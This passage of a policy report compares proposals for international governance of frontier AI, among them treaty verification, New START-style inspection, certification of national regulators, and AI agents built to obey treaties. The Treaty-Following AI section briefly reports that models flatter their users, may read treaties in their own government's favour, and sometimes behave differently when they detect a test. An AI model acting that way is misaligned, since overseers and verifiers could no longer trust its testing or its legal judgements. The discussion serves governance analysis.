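Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the wider literature in *International AI Institutions* (2023) and sorted proposals into seven models:

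- building scientific consensus;
- building political consensus and setting norms;
- coordinating policy and regulation;
- enforcing standards or restrictions;
- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies;
- carrying out joint research;
- distributing benefits and access.

WAICO combines the third model with the last and includes some of the second. The UN's panel fits the first model, and its Global Dialogue fits the second. The US–China channel is an early version of the fifth. No existing body fits the fourth, the only model that centres on verifying compliance and responding to violations. Because Maas and Villalobos classify institutions by their main purpose, their review helps explain what a body might be for, but not how it would handle a contested case.

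Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a "conditional" treaty in 2025. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as they passed audits of their models, information security and risk management. National AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause work if the risk became unacceptable. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, formed a network of such institutes in 2024 to share testing methods. The network had no power to pause work, and China wasn't a founding member.

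This design would let AI progress continue until auditors found a reason to stop it, so it might attract governments that reject a halt. It also depends more on judgement than the MIRI draft does. Inspectors can measure whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but two competent institutes could disagree about whether a model's risk was unacceptable. Under the proposal, governments would revise thresholds regularly, but it includes no procedure for settling that kind of disagreement.

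In an article published on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing in Shanghai, Huang describes an organisation with the same name as the real one but far more authority. It would set binding standards for high-risk uses of AI, monitor compliance, operate an incident-reporting system and coordinate enforcement. States would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as they became willing to accept more obligations.

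Huang draws on different organisations for parts of his design. He borrows the International Civil Aviation Organization's rule that a state must notify the organisation when it departs from a common standard, which makes deviations visible without forbidding them. One body would manage shared computing power and another would evaluate frontier models, each under its own protocol and voting rules. An advisory council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice.

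He says the organisation would have ways to resolve disputes and monitor compliance, but he doesn't say who would hear a case, how long it would take or whether the losing state could appeal. He also doesn't specify what coordinated enforcement would involve. The article is short, but a government would need those answers to decide whether to join.

### The five functions compared

In this table, "provided" means the text assigns the function to someone and describes how it works. "Partly" means the text covers only some of the function, makes it voluntary or promises it without a procedure. "Not established" means published accounts or the proposal's general terms do not show whether the function is included.

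| Body or proposal | Verification | Rule clarification | Dispute settlement | Revision | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO agreement | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Council of Europe convention | Partly: parties report on themselves | Partly: non-binding recommendations | Partly: negotiation, with the conference's help | Provided, but every party must accept | Absent |
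| US–China dialogue and channel | Absent | Absent | Partly: a way to ask about incidents | Absent | Absent |
| Lewis Ho and others' four models | Partly: one body might monitor | Not established | Not established | Partly: standards would need updating | Partly: control over chips |
| Maas and Villalobos's seven models | Partly: in the enforcement model | Not established | Not established | Not established | Partly: in the enforcement model |
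| Conditional AI safety treaty | Provided: audits by safety institutes | Not established | Not established | Partly: regular review of thresholds | Partly: institutes can pause work |
| Huang's design | Partly: monitoring without detail | Not established | Partly: promised without detail | Partly: later protocols | Partly: promised without detail |
| MIRI draft | Provided | Partly: research limits only | Partly: a council but no independent judge | Provided | Provided |

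No text in the table fully provides rule clarification or dispute settlement. Verification and revision each have two full entries, but the proposals give verification far more detail than revision. Four of the MIRI draft's articles are mainly about checking compliance, through rules on chip production, chip use, research and challenge inspections. One article covers disputes, two cover review and revision, and none is mainly about clarification. Scholefield and her co-authors discuss five processes for an AI agreement: scientific consensus, standardisation, auditing, verification and incentives. They don't discuss interpretation or disputes.

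Verification also has its own research field. Engineers have attached sensors to chips, designed devices that fingerprint a data centre's traffic and tested how well satellites find hidden sites. Nobody seems to have tested whether lawyers and engineers could settle a dispute about a training run within ten days, though such a test would cost less than most of those experiments.

Existing bodies follow a different pattern. The Council of Europe's convention has clauses on interpretation, disputes and amendment but relies on parties to report on themselves. Diplomats can insert standard language for those clauses into almost any treaty, whereas an inspectorate costs money and intrudes on states.

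Researchers have good reasons to start with verification. A tribunal could do little without reliable evidence, and verifying what a chip computes requires new technology, while a dispute clause may not. But the standard clauses come from regimes that could tolerate delay. Under the Council of Europe's amendment rule, for example, one reluctant party could keep an outdated compute threshold in place indefinitely.

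### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Proposals for AI verification cite the IAEA more often than any other model, but some specialists think it is the wrong one. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House reached that conclusion in a 2023 article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Ian Stewart, a non-proliferation expert, raised similar doubts the same year in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*.

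Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh, and a state that sends a kilogram abroad no longer has it, whereas someone who shares a model's weights can keep the original. Weapons-grade uranium also has few civilian uses, but the same AI model can help design a drug or a cyberattack.

The usual reply is that an AI inspectorate would count chips, not models. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND working paper on verification layers, concluded that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development on thousands of specialised chips to a level that nuclear arms control had handled successfully. That preparation would include ways to check hardware without revealing secrets, and an early, incomplete verification system that governments could expand quickly.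 His conclusion applies to large-scale training, though, and does little to address the worry about models that someone has already copied.

Another difference is that nuclear limits rest on stable physics. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount someone would need for a bomb. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in 1995 that this was several times too high, but neither they nor the agency expected the amount needed to shrink every year. The compute needed for a given AI capability might fall by two-thirds a year, which would quickly weaken a compute threshold. The IAEA has never had to revise its basic quantities at anything like the speed AI would require, which may be one reason proposals modelled on it devote so much space to inspectors and so little to updating the rules.

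The political conditions also differ. Governments negotiated the IAEA's statute after Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do, while experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled most nuclear technology in the 1950s. A state can order its companies to admit inspectors, but the companies can lobby beforehand against a treaty that requires inspections.

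Huang accepts that AI and nuclear technology are different. He uses the IAEA as a precedent because it had to both promote and restrain a technology, and because it developed inspections that become more demanding as the risk rises. This is a sensible use of the analogy. Plutonium and chips can both be kept in buildings that inspectors need to enter, so much of the IAEA's experience with access and seals is useful. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to changing limits quickly, and the WTO has more experience, good and bad, of settling disputes.

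### What governments and companies say they want

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States also voted against appointing the scientific panel in February 2026, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

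The Trump administration supports some forms of verification. In his September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He has also agreed to an incident channel with China. He seems to object to other countries having a say in how American companies build AI, which almost any inspectorate would give them.

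China says it wants global governance with the UN at its centre. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good", and WAICO grew out of the same diplomatic campaign. But SESEC notes that China's 2023 initiative on AI governance also stressed respect for national sovereignty. That principle appeals to governments that dislike Western pressure, and it would also give China a convenient reason to keep foreign inspectors out of Chinese laboratories.

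Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". At the White House, Xi instead said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither leader proposed a limit on training or offered to let the other country verify one.

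Some company leaders have asked for more than either government has offered. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", covering projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. In 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested an international research centre for the most advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, alongside a monitoring body like the IAEA. These statements carry little risk for the companies while no government is negotiating such a body, and they don't commit either company to support a particular treaty.

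Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning that humanity might not keep control of systems far smarter than people. In VOA's account, he urged AI researchers to leave the "default path" but didn't call for an international authority. The year before, he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which expects states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

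OpenAI's 2023 statement remains unusually specific for a company. It proposes an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how companies deploy their models. Individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a project had crossed the threshold for oversight if its government disagreed.

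## Dividing the functions among several bodies

One body could answer that question and another could send the inspectors. In nuclear governance, the IAEA inspects, the Security Council can impose sanctions, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting states, sets conditions for selling nuclear equipment. States could divide the functions of an AI agreement similarly, or leave some to national regulators, a rival state's inspectors or even AI systems.

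### One institution or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other regimes to address the question. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the WTO governs most world trade, whereas hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

The functions of an AI treaty rely on shared evidence, which is a strong reason to keep them in one body. Inspectors, the officials who interpret the rules and the panel that settles disputes may all need the same training logs. If three organisations did these jobs, a developer would have to trust all three with its secrets. Each would also need machine-learning specialists, who are scarce, and poorer states would struggle to send delegates to every meeting.

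Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Its parties didn't agree to phase these down until 2016, long after governments had begun trying to limit climate change. If two AI bodies disagreed about whether to count linked training runs as one, developers would follow the more lenient body.

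Governments can choose between forums too. In 2000 the European Union complained to the WTO that Chile had closed its ports to European boats fishing for swordfish nearby, and Chile took the conservation side of the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The EU and Chile suspended both cases in 2001, before the two bodies could issue conflicting rulings. Cihon and colleagues note that powerful states, above all the United States, have been best at moving issues to forums that suit them. Changing forums can also break a deadlock. Campaigners against landmines got a ban in 1997 by leaving the stalled UN weapons talks to pursue a new treaty.

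The main arguments against centralisation concern speed and failure. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold a year, it would fall more than 4,000-fold during a 91-month negotiation, weakening any compute threshold proposed at the start by the same factor.

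Lobbyists can also concentrate their efforts on a single central body, although powerful companies and states can afford to lobby several. If a prominent AI institution failed publicly, governments might be reluctant to try again. An institution that survived without achieving anything could block a better replacement. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body might be worse than a fragmented system, and that much depends on the details.

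They also argue that a decentralised system is harder to break, because all its parts would have to fail at once. That is true of bodies that can replace one another, such as two inspectorates watching the same data centre, but not of five bodies that each perform one of the five functions, because a case has to pass through all of them. If each body worked 90% of the time and their failures were unrelated, the whole process would work only 59% of the time.

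Part of their case against centralisation is weaker for a treaty on training compute. They were considering all of AI policy, from autonomous weapons to jobs, and a body with such a broad mandate would be hard to agree on. A treaty on chips and training runs would be much narrower. *International AI Institutions*, the review by Maas and Villalobos, also raises the possibility of a small central body that coordinates many others.

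### Bilateral inspection under New START

The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces without an international inspectorate. Each could have at most 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both met these limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

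Under New START, each side declared its forces twice a year and notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. Each could also make 18 inspection visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first had to say how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that the risk of exposure in these checks helped deter false declarations.

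New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a party worried about a new kind of weapon was supposed to raise it there. The commission could also revise technical details, and one of its agreements changed the procedure for exchanging data from missile tests. Like the earlier joint commissions, it couldn't overrule either government. Russia complained that it had no way to confirm that launchers the United States had converted could never carry nuclear weapons again. The United States replied that it had followed the treaty's conversion rules, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides were still discussing the matter in 2019.

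By then the two sides had carried out 294 inspections and exchanged 17,516 notifications. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and postponed a commission meeting that November, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications in response.

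Without inspections, American officials could still detect large changes in Russia's forces. They concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. Officials can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year without verification, but President Trump said he wanted a new treaty. On 17 February a State Department official said he knew of no informal agreement to keep the old limits (RFE/RL's *New START*). The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported that month that the two governments weren't negotiating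 a replacement.

A similar AI agreement between the United States and China could start without a new organisation, and each side would have inspectors it trusted. But a dispute about Taiwan could end the inspections, as the war in Ukraine ended those under New START. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 partly because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Losing inspectors would also matter more. A few extra warheads make little difference to a state that already has 1,550, but a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of the MIRI draft. Satellites couldn't replace the inspectors, because they can't show what chips are computing. Third countries would also be outside the agreement, so a company in one of them could train the system that the United States and China both feared, even if the two countries watched each other closely.

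### Certifying national regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that companies deal mainly with regulators from their own country. States would first agree on minimum standards for licensing AI. As examples, the paper suggests requiring licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The training threshold is the same as the MIRI draft's ceiling, but under this plan developers could exceed it with a licence.

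A new International AI Organization would then audit each country to see whether it had put the standards into law and could enforce them, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed the audit.

Air travel already works partly this way. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation safety, but other states decide whether to admit their planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments using ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, whose airlines could keep their existing US routes but couldn't add new ones. Mexico regained its earlier rating in September 2023.

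Trager and colleagues would strengthen the incentive by making trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying AI products from an uncertified neighbour could then lose its own certificate. Governments usually have to agree before they punish a violator together, but under this rule the punishment would follow unless they agreed to withhold it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement might break down if a few important markets left.

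Because domestic regulators would examine the companies, foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal secrets, but governments would be judging their own industries. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix's remark that people might not trust a lift if the sign said the building's owner had inspected it. They use this to argue that small states could benefit from having the organisation monitor their firms directly. The same concern applies to the United States and China, whose regulators would be checking companies that their governments want to win.

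The plan covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder. It would therefore not cover a secret government laboratory. Trade controls also work better on chips than on software, because customs officers can stop a shipment of processors but can't stop people from downloading a published model. A finished product may also show no sign of which AI helped design it.

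National laws would need considerable work before anyone could audit them against one standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the 20 jurisdictions regulate similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models they cover, 15 rely on a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical threshold, so a shared compute threshold would be new to most of the others.

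The organisation would set and update the standards with national regulators, so it would have some control over what they mean. One branch would certify countries and another would monitor firms, but neither would be an independent judge of the organisation's decisions. A country that lost its certificate could lose a great deal of trade and would want somewhere to appeal. It might challenge the trade restrictions at the WTO, but the other side could block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

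### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would normally follow its government's instructions but refuse to do anything that broke a designated treaty.

Suppose a ministry tells its agent to improve an old model in twenty training runs, each just below the MIRI draft's threshold. The agent would first identify the relevant articles and consider whether the runs might count as one. If the treaty had a body that issued rulings, the agent would check those too. It would then estimate the chance that the plan was illegal. If that chance exceeded the treaty's limit, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest a legal alternative.

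The main danger the article describes is AI agents that are loyal to a government but indifferent to law, which it calls "henchmen". Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and they may fear prosecution. An AI agent might have none of these restraints. It could also break a treaty without an explicit order, and its government could then deny responsibility. If other states knew that a government's agents would refuse illegal orders, they might accept less intrusive inspections of how that government used them.

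Somebody would still have to decide what the treaty meant. Language models tend to give answers that please their users, so an American agent and a Chinese one might each interpret "materially advance" in its own government's favour. In one experiment that the article describes, models correctly explained how to identify customary international law and gave plausible answers, but didn't use that method to reach them. In another, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a 2025 student competition in international law received average to superior scores. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker.

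The article suggests that a treaty might define an acceptable level of legal risk. Even a low level could permit many violations, because agents act so often. If a government's agents took 10,000 actions that each had just under a 1% chance of breaking the treaty, they would break it about 100 times.

Verification would also remain necessary, because a government could publish its agents' instructions and secretly run a different version. Joint tests would help, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. The government could also give the forbidden work to an ordinary agent or to human engineers. The article covers only agents that states use, while private companies do most frontier AI development.

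These agents would be most useful for obligations about how governments use AI, such as a promise not to attack hospitals' computers. They would be less useful for a treaty against superintelligence, because developers who could build a superhuman system that was certain to obey a treaty would have already solved much of the problem that the halt in the MIRI draft is meant to address.

### Confidence-building measures

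Confidence-building measures are weaker than any of these alternatives. With these measures, rival states voluntarily exchange information or agree on ways to communicate, so that they are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. There are usually no inspectors to check the information and no agreed penalty for a state that stops taking part.

In an article about the November 2026 talks between the United States and China, War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence and strategy outlet, argues that such measures are a more realistic aim than arms control. New START is no longer in force, AI has many civilian uses, and neither government wants to give up a military advantage it can't yet measure. But both want to avoid an accidental war. According to the article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during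 the American campaign against Iran.

The best precedents are from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Barack Obama used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents between their ships at sea.

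If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers, the American government could quickly tell China that nobody had ordered the intrusion and that engineers were shutting the agent down. China couldn't confirm this without evidence from the company that ran the agent, but it could watch whether the intrusion stopped before deciding how to respond.

When a state abandons a measure of this kind, other governments can also take that as a warning. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, the Vienna Document. Other governments learned that they could expect less openness, though not what Russia was planning. War on the Rocks acknowledges that such measures are unlikely to deter aggression and that talks about them can become an end in themselves. The measures also wouldn't stop either country from training a more powerful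 model.

### Which functions can be separated

The table shows who would perform each function under these arrangements.

| Function | New START model | Certification of regulators | Treaty-Following AI | Confidence-building measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Each side's inspectors and satellites | National regulators check firms; the organisation audits regulators | No performer: someone must still check the agents | No performer |
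| Rule clarification | The joint commission, if both sides agree | The organisation, through its standards | Each party's agents, or a body the treaty creates | No performer |
| Dispute settlement | No performer: the commission can only discuss | No performer | No performer unless the treaty creates one | No performer, though states can ask questions |
| Revision | The commission for technical details; the parties for limits | The organisation and national regulators | The parties | The parties, informally |
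| Response to violations | Each side, by withholding its own cooperation | Regulators penalise firms; states restrict trade | Agents refuse beforehand; no performer afterwards | No performer |

Several bodies can safely share verification, because an international inspectorate, a national regulator and a rival state's intelligence agency may each notice something the others miss. Responses to violations are also easy to divide, since states already control trade and sanctions.

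Rule clarification is harder to divide, because two bodies could interpret the same treaty differently. Revision has a similar problem if two bodies can set different thresholds for the same training run. A divided system would therefore work better if one body decided what the rules meant and everyone else, including regulators and AI agents, applied its interpretations.

The European Union's courts divide the work of interpreting EU law and applying it. When a case depends on an unclear point of EU law, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what the law means, and a country's highest courts normally must. The national court then uses the answer to decide the case. An AI treaty could similarly let national regulators and dispute panels send questions about its meaning to a single panel of lawyers and engineers. The panel would have to answer much faster than the Court of Justice,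 which usually takes more than a year.
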